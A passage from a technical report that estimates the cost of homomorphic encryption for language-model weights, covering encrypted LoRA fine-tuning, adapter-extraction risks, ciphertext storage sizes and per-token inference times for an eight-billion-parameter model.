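LoRA alone makes fine-tuning 5.5 times faster, and 70 percent of the time saved is in the optimizer, which updates the weights. The optimizer divides each update by a square root, which requires a polynomial approximation and bootstrapping for every ciphertext of weights. LoRA reduces those ciphertexts from 368 to 15. A weight owner doesn't need this saving, because the owner can train on unencrypted weights and encrypt the finished model.

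The inference times are more relevant to the owner. After full fine-tuning, every weight matrix in the two layers is encrypted, so 61.84 seconds is the inference time of a transformer with both its weights and its data encrypted. Only the embedding table stays readable. Full encryption adds 19.4 seconds, close to the 19.7 seconds expected from the timings for single products. The two layers together have about as many weights as twenty 768 × 768 matrices, and encrypting one such matrix adds 0.98 seconds.

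Softmax makes the slowdown look smaller because it takes up so much of the time in both versions. Rho and colleagues give no time for full encryption with the Gaussian kernel. If full encryption also added 19.4 seconds with that kernel, inference would take about 46 seconds instead of 26.5, or 1.7 times as long.

*Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) describes two common arrangements for language models, encrypting the weights and encrypting the queries, and says that the choice between them affects only latency. Most systems, including *AEGIS* (2026), encrypt only the queries.

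### Accuracy

Rho and colleagues tested the model on six tasks from GLUE, a benchmark for language understanding.

| Fine-tuning method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plaintext, all weights, softmax | 0.707 |
| Plaintext, all weights, Gaussian kernel | 0.710 |
| Plaintext, LoRA, Gaussian kernel | 0.677 |
| Encrypted, LoRA, Gaussian kernel | 0.662 |

The reduction, which they call minimal, varies by task. On CoLA, which tests whether sentences are grammatical, the score fell from 0.269 to 0.158. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, it rose slightly. The Gaussian kernel did not lower the average, so most of the loss comes from restricting the change to rank 2. The gap between plaintext and encrypted LoRA may be partly an artifact, because each plaintext score is the best of ten runs.

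Running inference under encryption barely lowered the scores. Rho and colleagues also took the models they had fine-tuned under encryption and ran them on unencrypted data, where the average score was 0.661. An owner who trains in plaintext and encrypts the weights afterwards should therefore avoid most of the loss in score.

### The products inside attention

The ciphertext–ciphertext products inside attention contain no weights. The server compares the queries Q with the keys K by computing QKᵀ or, with the Gaussian kernel, the distances between their rows. It then multiplies the resulting scores by the values V.

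The breakdown for one layer with LoRA and the Gaussian kernel shows how long these products take.

| Part of one layer's inference | Time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Products with readable weights | 1.35 s | 10.5% |
| Products with encrypted adapters | 0.85 s | 6.6% |
| Products inside attention | 1.87 s | 14.5% |
| Bootstrapping | 5.74 s | 44.5% |
| Everything else | 3.08 s | 23.9% |

Attention takes 1.87 seconds, which is longer than the computation with the unencrypted weights, although it needs only about a thirtieth as many multiplications of individual numbers. Encrypting the weights would not change the time attention takes.

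Attention also takes up a larger share of the work in longer texts, because its multiplications grow with the square of the number of tokens, while multiplications by weights grow only in proportion to the number of tokens. In a model of this width, attention would need about a thirtieth as many multiplications as the weights at 128 tokens, and about half as many at 2,048. Encrypting the weights should therefore slow long inputs by a smaller percentage than short ones.

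The adapters are slow for their size. The three in each layer have 9,216 weights, but they take more than half as long to run as the layer's roughly 5.9 million readable weights. At rank 2, each thin matrix fills only 1,536 of a ciphertext's 32,768 slots, and the server has to copy the numbers across the empty slots before multiplying. Rho and colleagues count 79 rotations and only 12 ciphertext–ciphertext products for each adapter. This is still more than four times faster than applying the 2018 method to the thin matrices.

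### FELID: a faster version of the same model

*FELID* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the encrypted adapters and the Gaussian kernel but changes the packing. Like *MOAI*, it packs the inputs by columns and interleaves a batch of texts, but it accepts batches of different sizes instead of a fixed 256. It also evaluates activation functions during bootstrapping rather than in a separate step. The table gives the number of key switches in one layer for a batch of 16 texts.

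| Products | Rho and colleagues | FELID |
|---|---|---|
| Readable weights for Q, K and V | 102,480 | 480 |
| Encrypted adapters | 2,208 | 102 |
| Comparing queries with keys | 20,160 | 23,448 |
| Multiplying scores by V | 23,424 | 7,512 |

Attention now accounts for 98 percent of these key switches. FELID compares queries with keys using a method that needs a few more key switches but uses three levels instead of seven, so the server has to bootstrap less often.

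FELID spreads each thin adapter matrix over twice as many ciphertexts as the input takes up, so the server can multiply without first copying weights between slots. In each layer, multiplying by the readable weights for Q, K and V took 5.8 seconds per batch, and the adapters added 0.45 seconds. The forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, took 372 seconds for both layers, so the encrypted adapters took about 0.2 percent of that time.

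FELID took 650.6 seconds to complete a fine-tuning step on 16 texts using one H200, a data-center GPU. The method of Rho and colleagues took 5,238 seconds on the same GPU with the same software, eight times as long. But FELID took 40.7 seconds per text, only 1.5 times faster than the 61 seconds Rho and colleagues reported on a consumer graphics card. They used a proprietary encryption library, while FELID uses an open-source one that is about five times slower at multiplying two ciphertexts. On the three GLUE tasks in both papers, FELID's average score after encrypted fine-tuning was 0.746, compared with 0.738 for Rho and colleagues.

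The measured slowdown from encrypting the weights also depends on the software. In FELID's library, a plaintext–ciphertext product takes 0.06 milliseconds and a ciphertext–ciphertext product takes 3.13 milliseconds, a ratio of 52 instead of 6. For a 768 × 768 weight matrix, FELID took 0.061 seconds per text with readable weights and 1.13 seconds with encrypted weights, 18.5 times as long. The product with encrypted weights is only slightly faster than in the tests of Rho and colleagues, while the product with readable weights is more than four times faster.

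Better packing can therefore widen the speed gap between readable and encrypted weights. The weight products for Q, K, V and the feed-forward part take about 41 of the 372 seconds in FELID's forward pass. If encrypting those weights made the products 18.5 times slower, the forward pass would take about three times as long. The slowdown might be smaller if the owner arranged the weights for this packing before encrypting them.

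### Secret adapters on a public model

A weight owner could reverse the roles by training an adapter on readable data, encrypting it under the owner's key and giving it to a host that runs the public base model. If the queries were encrypted under the same key, the host would do the same work as the server in Rho and colleagues' system, and hiding the adapter would add little time.

Encrypting the adapter hides only what the owner added to the public model. The base weights W stay readable and are a complete working model without the adapter. An owner who wants to hide the whole model therefore gains nothing from LoRA and has to encrypt W too, with the slowdown of full encryption.

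Encrypted adapters also save less computation when the client hosts the model and its data are unencrypted. The client could run the base model with ordinary arithmetic up to the first encrypted adapter, but from there on it would have to run every step homomorphically, including attention and the activation functions. Placing adapters only in the last few layers would reduce the number of homomorphic steps. *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses such a layout for secure fine-tuning, and the data owner runs the lower layers unencrypted on its own machine.

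A small adapter is also easier to copy from its outputs than a whole model, because the attacker already has the base model and only needs to fit the adapter. Xie and colleagues tested this on three earlier fine-tuning systems that hide the provider's adapter but show the data owner some intermediate results. In a system that revealed hidden representations (the activations after the adapted layers), a copy fitted on one batch of 32 examples gave the same label as the original on 99.2 percent of test inputs. A copy fitted using only the final scores agreed with the original on about 94 percent.

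The second figure is less alarming than it looks because a model that the data owner trained on its own examples, without access to the adapter, already agreed with the original on up to 92.2 percent of inputs in the three easier tasks. The difference between the copies and this independent model was larger on RTE, the hardest task, where the copies reached 82.9 to 93.0 percent agreement and the independent model reached at most 72.4 percent. Encrypting the adapter would not stop the attack if the user could read the scores.

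VeilTune prevents these leaks during training by using secure multi-party computation instead of homomorphic encryption. The provider and the data owner hold random-looking shares of every secret number and compute on them together, and only the provider receives the finished adapter. Accuracy stayed within 1.7 points of ordinary training on four tasks, but both parties must exchange messages throughout training.

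An adapter owner with its own server can avoid encrypting the weights. *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (Zhang, Zheng and Bao, 2025) gives the client the public base model and keeps the unencrypted adapter on the owner's server. Whenever the calculation reaches an adapter, the client encrypts the activations and sends them to the server, which applies the adapter and returns an encrypted result for the client to decrypt. Each homomorphic multiplication has one unencrypted factor, and the client computes the rest in ordinary arithmetic. With this method, a model with six billion parameters took 1.61 seconds per token.

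However, the client sees each adapter's output, and because an adapter is linear, the client could solve for its product AB after enough queries. Zhang, Zheng and Bao therefore modify the adapter's calculation and relate the difficulty of extracting the weights to learning with errors, the problem of solving linear equations whose answers contain small errors. Their method also requires the server to take part in every adapted layer for every token.

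## An estimate for an eight-billion-parameter model: storage and time

Rho and colleagues timed two small transformer layers with all their weight matrices encrypted. The published systems that run models with billions of weights on encrypted data leave the weights unencrypted. The totals below are therefore this report's own estimates, calculated from published encryption settings and timings. They assume a model the size of Llama 3 8B, whose eight billion weights take 16 GB at two bytes each.

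### Bytes per weight

A ciphertext is a pair of polynomials, each with N coefficients of log₂ Q bits, so it takes up 2N·log₂ Q bits. Dividing this by the number of weights in the ciphertext gives the size of one encrypted weight. N cancels out, so that size depends only on the modulus Q and how the weights are packed.

With slot packing, a ciphertext holds N/2 weights, and each weight takes up 4·log₂ Q bits. Garimella and colleagues give a ring degree N of 2¹⁶ and a modulus Q of roughly 1,500 bits as typical for realistic computations. At that modulus, a weight takes up about 6,000 bits, or 750 bytes.

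If the owner puts the weights into coefficients instead, a ciphertext holds N of them, and each takes 2·log₂ q bits. Bae and colleagues used a 54-bit modulus for their large matrix products, which gives 108 bits, or 13.5 bytes, per weight. Their RGSW format needs two such encryptions at a 94-bit modulus, or 376 bits (47 bytes) per weight.

| | Unencrypted | Coefficients, 54 bits | RGSW, 94 bits | Slots, 1,500 bits |
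|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes per weight | 2 | 13.5 | 47 | 750 |
| Expansion factor | 1 | 6.75 | 23.5 | 375 |
| One 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | 34 MB | 226 MB | 789 MB | 12.6 GB |
| Eight billion weights | 16 GB | 108 GB | 376 GB | 6 TB |
| One trillion weights | 2 TB | 13.5 TB | 47 TB | 750 TB |

These are minimum sizes because they assume that the owner stores each weight once and wastes no bits. A program that keeps 54-bit numbers in 64-bit words needs 16 bytes per weight instead of 13.5. Storing extra copies of the weights increases the size much more. The MNIST network of Jiang and colleagues grew more than 3,000-fold, mostly because the owner encrypted shifted or repeated copies of the weights.

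The expansion factor also depends on how compact the unencrypted weights are. *ENSI* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses BitNet, a type of language model whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1. Eight billion such weights fit into 2 GB at two bits each. Encrypted in the RGSW format, they would still take up 376 GB, 188 times as much, because the modulus has to leave room for the activations and the errors. ENSI also replaces multiplication by the weights with addition and subtraction, which made its matrix products 5.8 to 8 times faster than those of NEXUS, an earlier system. If the weights were encrypted, the host would have to multiply by each one.

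### Readable weights also grow

Encrypting the weights adds less storage than the factor of 375 suggests, because a host that computes in slots can't multiply a ciphertext by a two-byte number directly. It first has to encode the readable weights as polynomials with the same modulus as the ciphertext. An encoded plaintext is one polynomial and a ciphertext is two, so the plaintext takes half the space. With a 1,500-bit modulus, that is 375 bytes per weight, or 3 TB for the model. If the host encodes all its weights in advance, encrypting them only doubles the storage.

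In practice, encoded weights can take up far more than 3 TB. Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Cerium*, put them at 1.5 TB for BERT-Base and 112 TB for Llama 3 8B. The totals are this large because common packings repeat each weight many times to avoid rotations. The paper describes the growth as up to 100 times, but 112 TB is 7,000 times the size of the two-byte weights. At 375 bytes per copy, 112 TB would hold about 37 copies of every weight.

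Encoded weights are easy to compress when they repeat. If the numbers in the slots repeat every T slots, where T is a power of two, the encoded polynomial has at most 2T different values for each of the small primes that make up the modulus. Equal values also lie next to each other, so the host can store each one once. With 32,768 slots and a period of 256, it stores at most 512 values per prime instead of 65,536. For large models, Jayashankar and colleagues reduced the storage more than 100-fold without losing any information.

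Encrypted weights can't shrink this way. A ciphertext has to look random, so it has no repeated values even if the weights inside repeat. In the layout that takes 112 TB for encoded weights, ciphertexts would take 224 TB. To save space, the owner would have to encrypt a single copy of each weight and let the host copy it across the slots with rotations.

A host that can read the weights can keep them in compact form and encode them only when it needs them. This saves storage but takes time, as *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* shows. The paper's baseline uses the packing of THOR, a system designed for the smaller BERT. In this baseline, arranging and encoding the weights took 28.02 of the 44.10 seconds that one layer spent on matrix products. The host had to make 425,984 plaintexts per layer, which at 32,768 slots each could hold every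 weight 64 times. A new packing, Themis, lets the host use each plaintext with several input ciphertexts. Together with the system's other changes, it cut the time for all 32 layers from 1,651.9 to 366.4 seconds.

Measured memory use is correspondingly modest. Themis needed at most 58.9 GiB on one H100, a data-center GPU with 80 GB of memory. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same model on a single RTX 4090, which has only 24 GB. Its software keeps weights in compact form, loads them from the computer's main memory when needed, and uses spare GPU memory for the encoded weights that save the most time per byte.

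The storage that encryption adds therefore depends on whether the host would otherwise encode readable weights in advance. Encrypted weights take twice the space of encoded ones, but a host with readable weights can store only the original 16 GB and encode them as needed. A host with encrypted weights must store them in full unless the owner provides a way to recreate them from something smaller.

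### Shrinking the encrypted weights

The a-part of a fresh ciphertext is random and doesn't depend on the weights, so the owner can generate it from a short seed with a public random-number generator. The owner then sends the host only the b-part and the seed, and the host regenerates the a-part. This halves every encrypted total in the table, to 3 TB with slots, 188 GB in the RGSW format and 54 GB with coefficients. With slots, the encrypted weights are then no larger than encoded plaintexts.

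The host has to rerun the generator whenever it needs the a-part, or store the a-part and lose the saving. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in the RGSW format, the a-parts amount to 394 MB. A generator that produces 5 GB per second on one processor core would take 0.08 seconds, which adds about 9 percent to the 0.882 seconds needed to multiply the matrix by a single vector. The method works only for fresh encryptions, which include the stored weights, because the a-part is no longer the generator's output once the host has computed on the ciphertext.

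The owner can save storage by encrypting each matrix at the level where the host will use it. A ciphertext's size is proportional to the length of its modulus, and a product just before bootstrapping needs a shorter modulus than one early in the computation. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) runs Llama 3 8B with a modulus of about 53 bits plus 41 bits per level, and multiplies by the weights at levels between one and seven. One encrypted copy of the layers' slot-packed weights at those levels would take up about 600 GB instead of several terabytes. Encoded plaintexts would take up half as much, which agrees with the "hundreds of GB" the paper reports for them.

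A low modulus also makes the products faster. On a server processor, Yu and colleagues multiplied an encrypted vector by an unencrypted 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in 0.61 seconds at level 1, 1.33 seconds at level 4 and 4.31 seconds at level 13. However, few levels remain after the product, so the host soon has to bootstrap. Yu and colleagues chose the levels to minimize total time, but bootstrapping still took 360 of the 478 seconds per layer on that processor.

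In the shared-a format of Bae and colleagues, where k ciphertexts share one a-part, each coefficient takes up (1 + 1/k)·log₂ q bits instead of 2·log₂ q. For a matrix with 16,384 rows and a ring degree of 4,096, k is four, and a weight takes up 8.4 bytes instead of 13.5. Switching the results back to a single key took 0.027 seconds for 128 ciphertexts and 0.76 seconds for 4,096. Sharing a-parts saves little additional storage if the host already regenerates them from seeds, because they then take up almost no space.

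An ordinary stream cipher encrypts each weight by adding a secret number and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, so the encrypted weight takes no more storage than the original. The owner could store the model this way in 16 GB and give the host a homomorphic encryption of the cipher's key. The host then uses the encrypted key to compute the secret numbers in encrypted form and subtracts them, which leaves homomorphic encryptions of the weights.

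Suppose the weight is 7, the secret number is 12 and the cipher keeps remainders after division by 16. The cipher adds 7 and 12 to get 19 and stores the remainder, 3. The host subtracts an encrypted 12 from 3 and gets an encrypted −9, then has to take the remainder again to recover an encrypted 7. CKKS can't take remainders directly. Bootstrapping also needs a remainder, which it approximates with a polynomial, so a rough guess is that removing the cipher takes at least as long as one bootstrapping per ciphertext.

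Eight billion weights fill about 244,000 ciphertexts with 32,768 slots each. One bootstrapping takes 18.8 milliseconds on an H100 in measurements by You and colleagues, so one pass through the model would take about 76 minutes, plus the time to compute the secret numbers. This is far too long to repeat for every token. A host could make the pass once and keep the results, but would then need the full storage again. The method is therefore mainly useful for sending the model to the host or archiving it.

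Developers often prune a model by setting many of its weights to zero. If half the weights were zero, the owner could halve the storage by encrypting only the rest, but the host would learn where the zeros are. The computation would also be less regular. In *GPU Acceleration of Sparse Fully Homomorphic Encrypted DNNs*, D'Agata, Agulló-Domingo and colleagues (2026) multiply two encrypted matrices whose zeros are in known positions. Their method needs a separate product, a mask and usually rotations for each pair of matching nonzero entries. It ran about 2.5 to 3 times as fast on GPUs as on an ordinary processor.

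### Seven minutes of multiplication per token

To generate each token, a language model multiplies each weight matrix by one vector. Eight billion weights fill about 477 blocks of 4,096 × 4,096. Bae and colleagues multiplied one encrypted block in the RGSW format by an encrypted vector in 0.882 seconds on a single processor thread. At that speed, 477 blocks would take about seven minutes per token.

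The timings for larger blocks show roughly how uncertain this estimate is. Scaling up from 8,192 × 8,192 blocks gives about 520 seconds, and from 16,384 × 16,384 blocks about 310 seconds. At the speed for 4,096 × 4,096 blocks, a model with a trillion weights would take 14.6 hours.

With readable weights, the same method needs three quarters as many products, which would take about 315 seconds. Yu and colleagues, also using readable weights but with a different packing and processor, measured a similar 9.87 seconds per layer, or 316 seconds for all 32 layers. By this rough comparison, encrypting the weights would add less than two minutes of multiplication per token.

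But a whole token would take far longer than 420 seconds, which excludes attention, activation functions, bootstrapping and format conversions. Yu and colleagues' complete calculation on the processor took 477.81 seconds per layer, or 4.2 hours per token. Replacing the 316 seconds their products took with 420 seconds for encrypted-weight products would raise that total by less than 1 percent. The real increase would probably be larger, because the RGSW method would need additional format conversions around each product.

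The count also treats every weight as part of a matrix product. About half a billion of Llama 3 8B's weights are in its embedding table, from which the model only looks up one row per token. Garimella and colleagues note that most private systems do this lookup before the encrypted calculation begins. In Themis, the client does it, so the client needs a readable copy of the table. An owner who wants to hide those weights too would need the host to do the lookup. If the token is also encrypted, the host has to do the lookup homomorphically, which takes extra time.

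### Speeds with readable weights

Published GPU systems give a better idea of the total time, although they all leave the weights unencrypted. Each token takes much less time in a prompt, which the host can process in one batch, than in an answer.

Yu and colleagues speed up each step of generating an answer with an encrypted key-value cache, which stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens so that the host doesn't have to recompute them. The cache takes up about 17 GB for 1,024 tokens. You and colleagues process prompts with their own implementation of the algorithm from *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026), and wrote software that automatically divides the work among several GPUs.

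| Llama 3 8B with readable weights | Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | One token of an answer | One A100 | 97 s |
| Themis | 128-token prompt | One H100 | 366.4 s |
| You and colleagues | 128-token prompt | One H100 | 94.5 s |
| You and colleagues | 128-token prompt | Eight H100s | 25.3 s |
| You and colleagues | 128-token prompt | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 s |
| Park and colleagues | 128-token prompt | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 20 s |

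Jayashankar and colleagues report processing a prompt in 43 seconds on several GPUs. The fastest of these systems takes 0.74 seconds per prompt token on one H100, while an older A100 takes more than 90 seconds to generate each token of an answer.

Yu and colleagues' breakdown allows an estimate of how much encrypted weights would slow an answer. On the A100, one layer takes 3.02 seconds, including 0.69 seconds for the products with weights and 1.78 seconds for bootstrapping. If encrypting the weights made those products six times slower, as in the tests of Rho and colleagues, a layer would take 6.47 seconds and a token about 207 seconds instead of 97. With the 18.5-fold slowdown reported for one matrix in FELID, a token would take about eight minutes. Both estimates assume that the owner arranges the weights for this packing before encrypting them, and that the host has enough memory for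 the ciphertexts.

The packing can change the overall slowdown considerably. In MOAI, Zhang and colleagues also timed Llama 3 8B with one input token, averaged over a batch. Their figures add up to 24.08 seconds per layer, of which products with readable weights outside attention take 18.33 seconds, or 76 percent. In Yu and colleagues' system, the share is 23 percent on the A100 and 2 percent on the processor. If those products became six times slower, a MOAI layer would be 4.8 times slower, while Yu and colleagues' system would be 2.1 times slower on the A100 and 1.1 times slower on the processor.

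### Memory bandwidth

To produce one token, the host has to read every weight at least once. The table shows how long this takes, based on hardware figures from You et al. A PCIe 5.0 link, which connects a GPU to the rest of the computer, carries 63 GB per second. An H100 reads its own memory at 3.35 TB per second.

| Eight billion weights | Unencrypted, 16 GB | Coefficients, 108 GB | RGSW, 376 GB | Slots, 6 TB |
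|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving them over one PCIe link | 0.25 s | 1.7 s | 6.0 s | 95 s |
| Reading them at the speed of H100 memory | 0.005 s | 0.03 s | 0.11 s | 1.8 s |
| H100s needed to hold them | 1 | 2 | 5 | 75 |

With RGSW weights in main memory, the transfer would add six seconds to a token that already takes more than a minute and a half. With slot-packed weights at the full modulus, the transfer would take about as long as Yu and colleagues' whole calculation on the A100. Transferring the low-modulus version, which is about 600 GB, would take just under ten seconds.

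Data transfers within the GPU probably matter more. Garimella and colleagues found that basic homomorphic operations on slots use roughly 0.1 integer operations per byte moved to or from memory. An H100 can perform 33.5 trillion 32-bit integer operations per second, or ten for each byte it can move to or from memory, so a program with the 0.1 ratio would use only about 1 percent of its arithmetic capacity. The extra polynomial products that encrypted weights require would then matter less than the extra data, which include a second polynomial for every weight and the keys for relinearization.

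Ciphertexts are also too large for a processor's cache, the small, fast memory next to its arithmetic units. D'Agata and colleagues give the example of a 73.4 MB ciphertext at a ring degree of 2¹⁷, while a typical cache holds 40 to 50 MB. Each switching key takes up hundreds of megabytes more.

### Larger batches and faster chips

Batching reduces the memory traffic per token because the host can load a weight once and multiply it by many vectors. In the RGSW tests, a 4,096 × 4,096 block took 1.44 seconds for 64 vectors. At that rate, the whole model would take 687 seconds, or 10.7 seconds per token, compared with 420 without batching. With 4,096 vectors, the time falls only to about 5 seconds per token, because arithmetic then takes most of the time.

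A long prompt supplies such a batch by itself. When the model is generating an answer, the other vectors have to come from other conversations encrypted under the same key. A company running the model for its own staff could arrange this more easily than a public service could.

Adding GPUs gives a less than proportional speedup. Eight GPUs made the prompt calculation by You and colleagues only 3.7 to 4 times faster than one GPU did. The main limits were matrix products in attention and long chains of bootstrappings that have to run one after another. Products with weights are easier to divide, because each GPU can hold different matrices or parts of a matrix. Additional GPUs should therefore speed up the extra work caused by encrypted weights more than the rest of the calculation. They also provide memory to store the ciphertexts.

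Special-purpose chips may not be much faster than well-programmed GPUs. On small workloads, Cerium matched the speed of CraterLake, a published chip design. It came within a factor of 2.3 of ARK, another chip design, and within a factor of 4.4 of Cinnamon, which combines several chips. If a 4.4-fold speedup carried over to the 207-second estimate, a token would take about 47 seconds. Such a chip would still have to fetch hundreds of gigabytes of encrypted weights for every token or batch. At 63 GB per second, moving the 376 GB of RGSW weights would take six seconds, regardless of how fast the chip did the arithmetic.
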